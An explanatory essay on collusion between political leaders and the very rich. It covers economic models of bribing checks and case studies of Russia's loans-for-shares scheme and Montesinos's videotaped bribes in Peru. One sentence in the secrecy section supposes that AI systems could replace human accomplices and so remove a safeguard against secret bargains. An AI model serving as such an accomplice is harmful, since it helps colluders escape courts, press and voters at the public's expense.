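# Collusion between political leaders and the very rich, and institutions designed to prevent it

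## What collusion is and why it defeats checks

Collusion between political leaders and the very rich is a private bargain in which the two help each other escape checks at the public's expense. A check is any person or body that can expose, block or punish an abuse of power, such as a court, a legislature, a regulator, an auditor, a newspaper or the electorate. The political actor in the bargain holds or controls public office, and the economic actor's power comes from wealth or from control of a major company. They settle the bargain with side payments, which are anything of value that one person gives another in exchange for a decision or silence. Side payments can be cash, shares, contracts, campaign money, a job or protection from prosecution.

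In the Federalist Papers of 1788, James Madison defended the proposed American constitution. He called dependence on the people the primary control on a government, but added that experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions", among them the division of power between branches. Such precautions rely on watchers whose interests are separate from those of the people they watch. A rich publisher who owes the president nothing can print what the president would rather hide, and an independent regulator can fine the publisher. If the president and the publisher make a deal, the publisher can tell his reporters to drop a damaging story, and in return the president can tell the regulator to leave the publisher alone.

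### Where collusion begins and ends

Lobbying is the practice closest to collusion. A company that sends lawyers to argue against a tax pays the lawyers, and the minister gets only the argument. In an open political alliance the politician gets something, usually campaign money, but voters can see it and hold it against both parties. Elon Musk gave at least $132 million to the 2024 campaigns of Donald Trump and his Republican allies, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in the Fortune article *The great power gap*, and Musk was open about wanting to help Trump. On those facts alone, it was an open alliance. Ordinary bribery is secret and buys a decision, such as a building permit from an inspector, but it leaves intact the courts and the press that can check the inspector, whereas collusion targets them too. If an official threatens a firm with a tax raid unless it pays, the firm is a victim of coercion.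 A fair test for coercion is whether the owner ends up worse off than if the official had left him alone.

Nobody has drawn these borders in a way that everyone accepts. Most bribery laws require prosecutors to prove a quid pro quo, a specific favour in return for a specific benefit, and partners who have dealt with each other for years rarely need to name one. If a donor receives a licence eight months after giving money, he and the politician can both say, perhaps truthfully, that it would have been granted anyway. Economists tend to ignore the legal distinction. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, treat bribing and lobbying as one activity, in which the rich pay a politician on condition that he delivers a policy. That is reasonable for studying which policy results, but it does not help a judge decide whom to convict.

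The people involved also have reasons to choose their own label. A donor under suspicion will say he shares the politician's convictions, and a businessman on trial will say he was extorted. Sometimes the parties deny that any label applies. Watchdog groups have called the Trump family's cryptocurrency business a conflict of interest, while the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told Rogelberg that neither the president nor his family had ever engaged in one. Judging whether something comes "at the public's expense" also requires a baseline, because one economist may see a subsidy as a gift to a crony while another sees it as sound industrial policy.

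State capture is a wider term. It covers private interests going beyond single bribes to shape a state's laws, appointments or decisions for their own gain, and much of this may be legal. "Crony capitalism" is wider still. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) quotes a definition under which politics and business merge so far that government connections can make or destroy large fortunes. Neither condition requires a secret deal, but both make such deals easier to strike and harder to detect.

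### What each side has to sell

Money is the economic actor's most familiar asset. Rogelberg reports the charity Oxfam's estimate that 100 billionaire families supplied one in every six dollars that American candidates, parties and committees spent in the 2024 elections. The figure comes from an advocacy report by Oxfam, which campaigns for wealth taxes. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures lawful spending, not how many bargains the families struck with politicians.

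The help that media and technology owners can give a leader is harder to price. An owner of newspapers or television channels can provide friendly coverage, or silence about a scandal, without any money changing hands. Naudé argues that owners of digital platforms can offer even more, because they also influence how people make sense of events and can watch what those people do. He points out that the technology sector's share of the world's billionaires rose from 3% in 2001 to over 13% in 2024, and that democracy scores fell over the past decade in the ten countries with the most billionaires. A correlation over one decade proves little, and some of the ten countries, including China, were not democracies to begin with. Naudé also notes that Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies, and he suggests that their older industrial, financial and retail fortunes give their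 owners less control over the public. This hypothesis is worth considering, but it is based on a sample of only ten countries.

The political actor sells things that only a state can supply: contracts, licences, appointments, pardons, and enforcement so lax that a rival who obeys the law falls behind. Most of these cost the seller nothing. A financier might give half his fortune for a pardon that a president can grant without spending any of his own money. A broadcaster who drops a story to save a minister's job loses an evening's audience. Each side gives up something it values much less than the other does, at the public's expense. The gains can therefore be large enough to pay off many other people.

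### Tirole's supervisor

The standard economic model of collusion came out of the study of firms. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) starts from the claim that coalitions inside an organisation can badly damage it by reducing both supervisors' effort and the flow of information upward.

In the model, an owner hires an agent to do a job. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard. The owner does not, and employs a supervisor to find out. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing. He cannot forge proof, but he can hide it. An agent with an easy job would like to pass it off as a hard one, because the owner then pays him for effort he never makes. Suppose the pretence is worth 30 to him. If the supervisor finds proof that the job is easy, the agent will pay him up to 30 to hide it.

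The owner can respond by paying the supervisor more for proof than the agent can offer to suppress it. He can also offer terms that make the pretence less profitable. A rule is collusion-proof when no side payment the parties can afford would make cheating worthwhile for everyone whose help is needed. Tirole showed that the owner loses nothing by using only collusion-proof rules, because he could write any outcome of a side deal into the contract directly.

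Such rules still cost money, because a supervisor whose pay depends on whether proof turns up bears a risk and, if he is cautious, wants compensation for it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best rule in Tirole's model as a compromise between breaking up the coalition and insuring the supervisor, and connects it to his later 1992 model, in which making a side payment is costly. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two ways to corrupt a supervisor, paying him to misreport what he found and paying him to stop looking. The second matters a good deal in politics, because a regulator who never investigates has no evidence to hide and nothing to confess later.

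The model describes collusion fairly well if citizens are the owner, a court or an auditor is the supervisor, and the political and economic actors together are the agent. It fits badly in one respect, because Tirole's owner writes the contract and sets the supervisor's pay, while in politics the politician whom the supervisor should be watching often does this and citizens mostly don't.

### The price of silence

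A small calculation carries Tirole's logic over to several checks at once. Suppose the partners expect a total gain G from their bargain, and that any one of several checks could wreck it. A check that stays honest enjoys a reward w, which stands for whatever salary, reputation or promotion it would lose by selling out. If it does sell out, it runs a chance q of detection and a penalty F. So it gives up w + qF on average, and it wants at least that much in return. Side payments lose value on the way, since a judge with a suitcase of cash can't easily buy a house with it. Let k be the value to the receiver of each unit paid. The partners must then pay each check (w + qF)/k, and the bargain pays if

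G > the sum, over all the checks, of (w + qF)/k.

Suppose w = 10, q = 0.2, F = 50, k = 0.5 and G = 100. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the check gives up 10 + 10 = 20. Because half of every payment is wasted, the partners must spend 40 to deliver 20.

| Arrangement | Cost of silence | Does the bargain pay at G = 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 80 | Yes |
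| Three independent checks | 120 | No |
| Three checks, all under one party leader | As little as 40 | Yes |
| Three checks, but the partners buy the prosecutor first and q falls to 0.05 for the other two | 40 + 25 + 25 = 90 | Yes |
| Three checks, and the payment is lawful (q = 0, k = 1) | 30 | Yes |

The third check in this example is worth far more than the second, because it turns a profitable bargain into a losing one. But it has to be independent of the other two. If one party leader can instruct the judge, the committee chairman and the regulator, the partners need only satisfy the leader. The prosecutor's row shows that once the prosecutor has been bribed, everyone else can be bribed for less, an effect that a simple count of institutions misses. The last row shows why the border with lobbying matters. If the partners can pay in lawful campaign money or a well-paid job after office,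 the receiver keeps the full benefit without fear of punishment, and the price of silence drops by three quarters. A leader who pays in promotions does even better, since the public bears the cost.

A designer can use the same calculation to find how large the honest reward, w, must be to stop the bargain. With two checks, it must be at least 15 each, or 30 in total. With three, it must be at least about 6.7 each, or 20 in total. With five independent checks, the fear of detection is enough without any reward. Giving more people the power to object is therefore cheaper than paying a few of them well, as long as they stay independent and the chance of detection doesn't fall.

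The arithmetic is incomplete. The people who run a check can demand more than the minimum of 40 if they know the partners need them. In a legislature that decides by majority, the partners need to buy only enough members to win the vote. Rewards and penalties also rarely grow with the prize. If G is 10,000 because a state oil company is at stake, the formula requires 250 independent checks, and no constitution has that many. Real prices rarely become public, though records of some survive from Peru in the late 1990s.

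### Separated powers under one party

The party leader in the table illustrates a weakness in the classical theory. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue that separating powers is valuable because the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests. Policy requires the consent of both, so each disciplines the other. For example, the president can set taxes while the legislature decides on spending. A president who cannot keep the revenue has little reason to tax people heavily for the benefit of legislators.

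The protection therefore lasts only as long as the president and the legislators are in conflict. If they agree to split the proceeds, both will consent, and the need for joint consent protects nobody. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the work, Persson, Roland and Tabellini infer that in parliamentary systems, where the legislature helps choose the executive, the rules of appointment have to keep the two from colluding.

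A political party can align the branches of government without a secret deal. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), by Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that rivalry between Congress and the president depends largely on whether different parties control them. When one party controls both, its members of Congress share the president's electoral fortunes and have little to gain from investigating him. This loyalty is lawful and usually harmless, but it may let a financier who wants to buy favors pay one party instead of paying for influence in each branch separately.

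### Why a checked president can be cheap

Acemoglu and colleagues raise a different doubt by asking why voters, who ought to like limits on presidents, have removed them by large majorities in Latin America. In Venezuela, 72% of voters in a December 1999 plebiscite ratified a constitution that reduced the legislature to one chamber and moved powers to President Hugo Chávez. In September 2008, 64% of Ecuador's voters approved a similar change for Rafael Correa, and in January 2009, 61% of Bolivia's did so for Evo Morales.

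The model has a poor majority, a rich minority and a president who comes from the poor. He sets a tax, and the revenue can go to the poor, to the rich or to himself. Economists call the part he keeps rents. He values rents and, to some degree, the welfare of the poor, but each addition to his rents matters less to him than the one before. Under checks and balances, the legislature prevents him from keeping any rents. With probability p, the rich organise and can offer him a bribe.

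Without checks, the president taxes at the maximum rate, keeps the amount he wants, R, and passes the rest to the poor. The rich can't bribe him because he already has his favourite outcome. Any offer he would accept must leave him and the poor at least as well off as before, so the rich would gain nothing from it. With checks, he keeps nothing and the poor receive all of the revenue until the rich get organised. Even a modest bribe then appeals to him, and he cuts redistribution in exchange, to zero if he cares mostly about money. In the terms of the earlier inequality, checks leave him without rents, which makes each unit paid worth more to him, so k rises and a smaller bribe is enough.

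An unchecked president costs poor voters R for certain, while a checked one costs them the entire revenue T with probability p. They do better without checks when pT > R, or p > R/T. If revenue is 100 and an unchecked president would keep 20, they should vote to remove the checks if they think the chance of a successful bribe is above one in five. The threshold is different if the president cares more about the poor, but a higher p still counts against checks. Better organisation therefore helps the rich only up to a point. Their income rises with p until the threshold and then drops, because voters remove the checks that had made the president cheap enough to bribe.

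Honest courts can lead voters to keep their checks. If judges detect and stop bribery with probability s, the danger of bribery falls from p to (1 − s)p. With p at 0.3 and s at 0.5, it falls to 0.15, which is below the threshold in the example, so the voters keep the checks. If the judges can be bribed too, the rich have to pay them as well as the president. This added expense may lead voters to keep the checks even if the rich can always organise, provided politicians care enough about the poor. The model's case against checks therefore applies to constitutions that cut a president's income but do nothing to restrain those who offer bribes.

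It is unclear how far the model explains Latin America. Acemoglu and colleagues find many speeches against an "oligarchy" that controlled the legislature, but they concede that the presidents never argued that checks make a leader cheaper to buy. The speeches are consistent with the model, but any populist would attack an oligarchy. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) offer a rival account, in which presidents win support for looser checks by claiming that radical reform requires them. They point to leaders with pro-market programmes as well as anti-market ones, which is hard to square with a theory in which voters give up checks to secure redistribution. Both accounts could still be true of different countries.

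### Secrecy, verification and enforcement

All these models assume that the conspirators will keep their bargain. Acemoglu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the president receives the bribe if he delivers the policy and nothing otherwise. Real partners have to enforce the deal themselves because it is illegal.

The partners have to keep their bargain secret, and everyone whose help they buy is a possible witness. Suppose each insider has a 5% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. The secret then has about a 60% chance of surviving the year with ten insiders, and about 21% with thirty. The need for accomplices is therefore a safeguard, and AI systems that could do their work would weaken it. The partners can reduce the danger by making the favour legal first, but that generally requires the legislature, which brings in more people.

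Colluding parties also have to verify that each side performed. A judge who takes money and rules for the payer may have meant to rule that way all along. A minister who promises to stop an investigation can report that he tried. A vote that nobody can observe is nearly worthless to a buyer, which is the main argument for the secret ballot. Receipts, recordings and witnesses would settle such doubts, but prosecutors could use them as evidence, so better verification makes the deal harder to hide.

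The partners also have to enforce the bargain without a court, since no judge will order a president to hand over the oil licence he promised for a bribe. The prospect of future business can hold them together, and so can the ability of each to ruin the other. If the bargain brings a partner 10 a year and has a 90% chance of surviving each year, its future is worth 90 to him (10 × 0.9 / 0.1), and he will report it or turn on his partner if doing so brings him 100. At a survival chance of 95%, the future is worth 190 and he stays. An approaching election can therefore weaken a coalition even if the leader goes on to win, because it lowers the bargain's expected chance of survival. Mutual blackmail works only while both sides can carry out the threat. A leader who has since gained control of the police and the courts has much less to fear from a banker's files, as several of Russia's richest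 men learned after 2000.

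## Russia, 1995 to 2003: bankers finance a president and receive state companies

In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin needed money and television coverage, and Russia's new bankers could provide both. He faced re-election in June 1996, and many expected his Communist opponent, Gennady Zyuganov, to win. His government had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from selling state companies in 1995 but had raised only about $36 million by September. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, had banned the sale of state holdings in oil companies. Vladimir Potanin, a banker, proposed that the government get round the ban by borrowing against the shares instead of selling them.

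Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, reconstructed the programme that followed. It had four steps:

1. The government offered a block of shares in a state company as security and invited bids for the right to lend against it.
2. The winner lent the money and managed the shares in trust.
3. If the government had not repaid by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit.
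4. The government did not repay, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

In total, the lenders supplied about $800 million, secured by shares in 12 companies. The original list had 43 companies, but most of the managers got theirs removed.

The auctions were open to abuse because interested parties ran them. In *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) describe the classic case, in which a banker shut out the other bidders and awarded himself the stake for slightly more than a very low reserve price. The managers of the oil company Surgutneftegaz held their auction in a remote Siberian town and allegedly had the local airport closed for the day, and the company's own pension fund won.

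### The sale of Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky of Bank Menatep won the right to lend the state $159 million against 45% of the oil company Yukos. The shares were auctioned the following year in a sale that was supposed to give the state most of any rise in their value. It added less than $1 million, bringing the state's total receipts to $159.8 million. On the stock market, the same shares were worth about $290 million when the programme began and $298 million when the loan fell due.

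Mikhail Fridman and Pyotr Aven of Alfa-Bank complained angrily that the organisers had excluded them from the programme. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars above the winner's. Treisman adds that some of these bidders may not have had the cash.

The later value of the stake depends heavily on the date. At the end of 1999 the market valued all of Yukos at $235 million, so 45% was worth about $106 million, less than Khodorkovsky had paid. At the end of 2003, 45% would have been worth nearly $15 billion. He had also taken on a company with debts that he put at $3 billion. The prices of 1995 and 1996 are a better guide to what the state gave up, and Treisman has them for the five most prominent stakes:

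| Company (buyer) | Stake | State received | Market value, Oct 1995 | Market value, Aug–Sept 1996 | Discount on 1996 value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (Khodorkovsky) | 45% | $160m | $291m | $298m | 46% |
| Sibneft (Boris Berezovsky) | 51% | $107m | $128m | $230m | 53% |
| Norilsk Nickel (Potanin) | 38% | $230m | $264m | $321m | 28% |
| Surgutneftegaz (its managers) | 40% | $88m | $288m | $795m | 89% |
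| LUKoil (its managers) | 5% | $41m | $383m | $340m | 88% |

Treisman concludes that the biggest winners were Soviet-era managers, the "red directors", rather than the bankers whom Russians came to call oligarchs. The table supports his conclusion, except that Surgutneftegaz's buyer also had to settle $227 million of the company's tax arrears. Adding that to the price eliminates the discount at 1995 values, but not at 1996 values.

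### What the election was worth to a lender

The lenders paid before the election but could not sell the shares until after it. Potential investors assumed that Zyuganov would cancel the deals if he won, most likely without compensation. According to an associate of Berezovsky, the financier George Soros called the Sibneft package worthless and offered to bet a hundred to one on a Communist victory. The lenders therefore needed Yeltsin to win. Khodorkovsky's stake was worth $298 million after Yeltsin's victory and would probably have been worth nothing to him if Zyuganov had won. On those figures, raising Yeltsin's chances by one percentage point was worth about $3 million to Khodorkovsky.

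Vladimir Gusinsky used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin's campaign. It is less clear who ultimately paid for the tycoons' financial support. David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* concluded that they made a net profit from the campaign because the government gave them special deals on low-cost bonds. If he is right, the public paid for at least part of that support.

The government and the tycoons did not entirely trust each other. In April 1996 the prime minister and the head of the privatisation agency talked openly about repaying the loans, which would have deprived the lenders of the shares. The tycoons then called on all sides to cooperate and met Zyuganov to discuss it. Treisman cannot tell whether they meant this as a threat to the Kremlin, but such a threat would have been sensible.

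Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister who disliked how the auctions were run, thought that Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Treisman doubts that the tycoons needed the inducement, because they had strong reasons to fear a Communist government anyway. His best example is Gusinsky, who received no shares in the programme and still put his television network behind Yeltsin. Loans for shares therefore cannot explain why voters lost an independent broadcaster during the campaign.

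The government's decision to let the shares go after Yeltsin had won is harder to explain. For about $800 million, it could have recovered stakes with a market value of more than $2 billion. Instead, it brought Potanin into the government as deputy prime minister. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin's aides were preoccupied with his heart surgery and thought it too dangerous to fight the lenders. Nobody has produced a concrete allegation of a payoff. This is some evidence that there wasn't one, because Gusinsky and Berezovsky fell out with the same officials over another privatisation in 1997 and used their media to attack them. The worst they publicised was a set of large book advances to members of the privatisation team, which they linked to the 1997 sale.

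### How much damage it did

In the standard account, the state gave away its best companies to insiders, who stripped the companies' assets while the population grew poorer. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that the scheme left the companies close to bankruptcy. Critics compared the prices insiders paid with the value of Western oil companies per barrel of reserves, or with share prices in late 1997, when some of the Russian companies traded at many times their 1995 value.

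Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt and that the winners then squeezed out minority shareholders "in ways fair and foul". He rejects most of the rest:

- The stakes made up 8–10% of a very small stock market. The state gave away more, about $2.5 billion, in shares of the gas company Gazprom alone.
- State companies elsewhere typically sold their shares about 34% below the market price, so the oligarchs' discounts were not extraordinary.
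- From 1999 to 2003, output rose by 62% at the oil companies sold to oligarchs, 46% at those sold to red directors and 15% at those the state kept.
- The poverty rate averaged 28% in the four years before the programme and 24% in the four years after it.

His argument about price is weaker than his argument about output, because sellers elsewhere accepted a discount to attract enough buyers for a large block of shares, whereas the Russian auctioneers were turning buyers away. The size of the discount also depends on which year's prices are used. The three oligarchs in the table received a combined discount of $185 million at 1995 prices, but about $350 million at the prices of 1996, when the government chose not to repay.

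Guriev and Rachinsky traced who controlled about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003. Twenty-two private groups accounted for 39% of the sample's sales and 42% of its jobs, and for 72% of sales in the oil industry. Most of the groups' owners had not acquired their companies through loans for shares.

Guriev and Rachinsky also tested how well the oligarchs ran their firms by measuring productivity, or how much output grew for given amounts of labour and capital. In 2002 productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in oligarchs' firms than in those of other private Russian owners, and about 11 points faster in foreign-owned firms. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers one year and they found no such advantage for the oligarchs before 2002. They concede that the oligarchs may have picked firms with better prospects, and that political connections may explain part of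 the gap.

None of this measures the harm to checks on the government. If a broadcaster campaigns for the president, voters lose a critic even if oil output later rises. The scheme also let ministers get round a parliamentary ban by calling a sale a loan. But Treisman points out that the oligarchs lost most of their big fights with the government over the next three years, which suggests that they had less hold on it than they boasted.

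### Buying protection from the state

A 1999 survey shows how far firms in countries moving from communism to markets had come to rely on private deals with officials. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development commissioned face-to-face interviews with managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* describes a random sample with quotas for firm size and ownership. Most countries contributed 125 to 150 firms, and Russia contributed 550.

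In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) used the answers to distinguish three practices usually grouped together as corruption. Captor firms pay officials privately to shape laws, decrees and regulations. Influential firms shape the same rules without paying. Other firms bribe officials to affect how existing rules are applied, but these bribes brought them no measurable benefit.

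Captor firms grew faster than other firms, but only in countries where capture was already widespread. In those countries, growth in the enterprise sector as a whole was about ten percentage points lower over three years. Captors therefore had a reason to block reform, since they were doing well while the wider economy suffered. These findings are correlations based on what managers were willing to tell an interviewer, and weak growth may also have driven some firms to buy favours.

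The influential firms tended to be large and old, with ties to the state, much like Treisman's red directors, while the captors were more often new private firms with insecure property. New firms with weak property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as new firms with better protection. Many captors were buying only for themselves the security that a working court system gives everyone, and that security depended on the official who sold it.

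### The bargain after 2000

Vladimir Putin campaigned for president in 2000 on a promise to treat the oligarchs like any other entrepreneurs. On 28 July he met the leading ones and, according to Guriev and Rachinsky, offered them a pact. If they paid their taxes and did not use their political power, at least not against him, he would respect their property and leave the privatisations alone. Such terms could not have been written down, but in a poll a week later 57% of Russians had heard of them. At a meeting with business leaders that month, Putin also told them not to "blame the mirror", because they had largely formed the state themselves.

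In 2003 Khodorkovsky openly criticised corruption in Putin's administration and supported opposition parties and independent media. The authorities arrested him that year, and his partners were soon under arrest or in exile. Prosecutors accused him of fraud and tax evasion, which he denied. Guriev and Rachinsky interpret the case as punishment for breaking the pact. By early 2005 Yukos shares had lost about 80% of their value, although oil prices were at record highs. The tax authorities then broke the company up, and the state oil company Rosneft took over much of it. Gusinsky and Berezovsky, who had owned much of the critical press, were already in exile.

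In 2003 the ruling party, United Russia, raised $150 million from oligarchs. The Kremlin also had them each pay $10 million towards renovating a palace near St Petersburg. The renovation cost $300 million, though a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Some of the donors complained anonymously that they could not refuse, which makes these payments look more like coercion than collusion.

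### Why the rich partner could not hold the ruler to his word

According to Guriev and Rachinsky, Putin kept the pact, because he punished Khodorkovsky for breaking it and let most of the others keep their companies. But Putin alone decided what counted as a breach, whereas a judge could have decided that for an ordinary contract. Khodorkovsky may have thought he could support other parties as long as he did not challenge Putin himself.

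Economists call this a commitment problem: a promise is worth little if the person who makes it can later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. This can be expensive for the weaker side, as an invented example shows. Suppose an oil company earns 100 a year and its arrangement with the ruler has a 90% chance of surviving each year, which makes the company's future profits worth 900. A ruler who seized the company would run it badly and get only half of that, 450. To dissuade him, the owner must offer payments whose future value is also 450, which means 50 a year, or half the profits. If independent courts would block four seizures in five, the ruler could expect only 90 from trying, so the owner could pay him 10 a year instead of 50.

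In 1996 the tycoons had some of the protection that courts would normally provide, because Yeltsin needed their television and money to survive an election. Putin did not need them in the same way, and he commanded the police. An oligarch could still seek protection abroad by selling a large stake to a reputable foreign investor, whose government might object to a seizure. But an early sale brought a poor price, and he risked losing everything while he waited for a better one. He also could not count on public sympathy, because the rigged auctions that had given the oligarchs their companies made it popular to take them away. In a July 2003 poll, 88% of Russians said that all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77% wanted a full or partial review of the privatisations.

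## Peru, 1998 to 2000: the price of each judge, legislator and broadcaster

At the end of the 1990s, Peru's government paid the owners of the main television channels in cash to keep its critics off the air, whereas in Russia the rich received shares for helping the president. Vladimiro Montesinos, a former army officer, made the payments in Peru and kept records. The army had discharged him, accusing him of selling secret documents to the United States, and in the 1980s he had worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. Alberto Fujimori, a political novice with no party organisation behind him, won the presidency in 1990, made Montesinos his adviser and let him run the National Intelligence Service (SIN, from its Spanish initials).

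Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, suspended the constitution and gained control over the judges. Peru held elections again in 1995, and by 1998 Montesinos was working to win Fujimori a third term despite a constitutional limit. McMillan and Zoido (*How to Subvert Democracy*, 2004) used Montesinos's records to work out what he paid the people who might have stopped him.

The SIN was convenient for paying bribes because its budget was secret and Congress did not supervise it. By 2000 Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million of that budget a month without explaining why, and other state agencies passed him about $750,000 a month off the books. His bribes to judges, legislators and broadcasters came to roughly $3.5 million a month, so these two sources covered only about half. He also siphoned money from state contracts and asked his partners in arms deals to contribute. American officials told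 the Center for Public Integrity that the CIA had given at least $10 million over the decade to an anti-drug unit he controlled.

Fujimori later claimed not to have known what his adviser, Montesinos, was doing. Montesinos swore to a judge in 2001 that the president had authorised and supervised every payment to legislators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru's Ex-Spy Chief Ties Bribes to Fujimori*. Each man had a reason to blame the other, though McMillan and Zoido find Fujimori's denial implausible.

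### Why he filmed his own bribes

Montesinos was dealing with more than 1,600 people and needed to remember who had promised what, which alone might explain the receipts. The video recordings also helped him hold people to bargains that no court would enforce.

Montesinos's contract with Channel 2, signed on 6 November 1999, shows how careful he was. The owners agreed to clear each day's headlines with him and to get his written approval before broadcasting any interview with a candidate. In return they got $500,000 a month until the election of 9 April 2000. If he paid late, he owed them a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. As security, they gave him a letter of credit each month for the same amount, which he was to burn once they had done their part. He kept the only copy of the contract, which called him "the Contractor".

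Broadcasters were easy to check on because anyone could watch the news. Montesinos had staff monitor it around the clock and time how much of it favored or opposed the government. Legislators were harder to monitor, so he had those who changed sides sign a receipt, an application to join Fujimori's party and a promise to take instructions from him. McMillan and Zoido add in an earlier draft of their paper that he secretly compared people's signatures with the ones on their identity cards.

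Montesinos paid most people monthly, so anyone who broke the bargain lost future income. He could also threaten to release the recordings, but he appeared in them too, so exposing a judge would ruin them both. The threat was therefore believable only if he was about to lose power anyway. Until then, both sides had reason to keep quiet. The recordings also protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss a man able to destroy him.

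The archive of recordings was the weak point. Blackmail could restrain the people who appeared in the recordings, but a clerk with access to them had much less to lose from a leak.

### What each check cost

McMillan and Zoido had transcripts of 66 meetings, a set of receipts from a Peruvian journalist and the reports of congressional investigations. Some of the testimony came from subordinates who had betrayed Montesinos in return for shorter sentences, so they looked for a second source wherever they could. The table combines their estimates with the total of the payments they list for Fujimori's side.

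| Check | Payment to one recipient, per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Mostly $5,000–10,000 in the higher courts | About $250,000 |
| Opposition legislators | Mostly $5,000–20,000, with one at $50,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Fujimori's own legislators and ministers | $3,000–30,000 | About $148,000 for the nine listed |
| Newspapers | About $60,000 for the tabloid *El Tío* | Unknown |
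| Television channels | $500,000 for Channel 2, $1.5 million for Channel 4 | More than $3 million |

Bribing the television channels cost at least ten times as much in total as bribing the opposition in Congress. McMillan and Zoido put the typical channel owner's bribe at about a hundred times a politician's. If a politician got $15,000, that ratio is right for Channel 4, the most watched channel, but the ratio for Channel 2 is closer to 33.

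These totals are less precise than they appear. McMillan and Zoido say that Channel 5 got about as much as Channel 2, which would bring the three big channels to only $2.5 million a month, but they also list a $9 million contract for Channel 5. If that contract ran for six months, as the others did, it was worth $1.5 million a month, and the total of more than $3 million a month seems to depend on that figure. The judges' receipts add up to about $100,000, and the rest of their total is an allowance for 26 others whose payments left no record. Only one judge is known from video to have been paid monthly. If the others were paid less often, the judges cost even less than estimated.

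### Why television was dear

The channel owners were rich, so a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that the owners' wealth fully explains their price, because the channels were deep in debt. They point instead to the number of people Montesinos needed to bribe.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides, so the majority would survive if any one of them backed out. He paid five more to stay in their parties and inform on them. The other 52 opposition members could refuse without doing him much harm. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges, and in the lower courts he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. By 1997 the government had moved 73% of the judiciary into provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them.

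Television was different because one independent channel could tell everyone what the others were hiding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Montesinos needs ten legislators and thirty would sell for 1 each. A legislator who demands 5 loses the sale to a colleague, so the majority costs about 10. Suppose also that silence on all three big channels is worth 100 to him, but silence on only two is worth nothing. Each owner can then threaten to destroy the full 100. They cannot all collect that much, but if the three owners and Montesinos split it evenly, he pays them 75. The owners can claim a share of everything he gains because he needs all of them, whereas competition keeps the legislators close to the minimum they would accept.

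McMillan and Zoido also argue that voters can remove a government only if enough of them act together. A citizen who knows about a bribe may still stay at home if she doubts that others know. A broadcast makes the bribe what economists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. Judges and opposition politicians also rely on broadcasts, because their accusations have little effect if nobody hears them.

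They write the value of control as V(M, J), where M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J does the same for the courts. Their claim is that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

Bought courts are worth more to a ruler who already controls television, but they are probably worth something to one who doesn't, because Montesinos used a court to get a television channel. Channel 2 belonged to Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born Peruvian, and in 1997 it reported on the torture of SIN agents and on Montesinos's unexplained income. Ivcher told Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that he had turned down $19 million for control of his news programme. The government stripped him of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to the minority shareholders, who later accepted Montesinos's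 $500,000 a month.

By Ivcher's account, the offer he refused was worth more than three years of those payments. His treatment must also have lowered what other owners asked for, since they had seen what happened to people who refused. But the seizure of his channel led to demonstrations in Lima and condemnation abroad, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it took up the case. An owner could therefore demand payments up to roughly the point at which the government would rather go through that again than pay.

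### The channel he did not buy

Canal N, a cable news channel with tens of thousands of subscribers, belonged to the owners of *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. In one recording, Montesinos dismissed the paper because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached 2 million people. He may have thought Canal N harmless because its audience was also small, or known that the family would not sell.

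Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, stole a recording in which he paid an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. The recording reached two other congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico. Iberico was a journalist, and Montesinos had once paid Channel 9 $50,000 to fire him and a colleague, Cecilia Valenzuela, who went on to run an internet news agency that investigated the SIN's links to arms smuggling.

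Olivera showed the recording at a press conference on 14 September 2000, and Canal N played it repeatedly. Montesinos warned the owners of the other channels, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." They broadcast it anyway. Activists had put up large screens in the streets for people without cable, and owners could no longer keep the recording secret by refusing to air it. On 16 September Fujimori promised new elections in which he would not stand, according to *Attacks on the Press 2000* (2001), a review by the Committee to Protect Journalists. In November he faxed his resignation from Tokyo.

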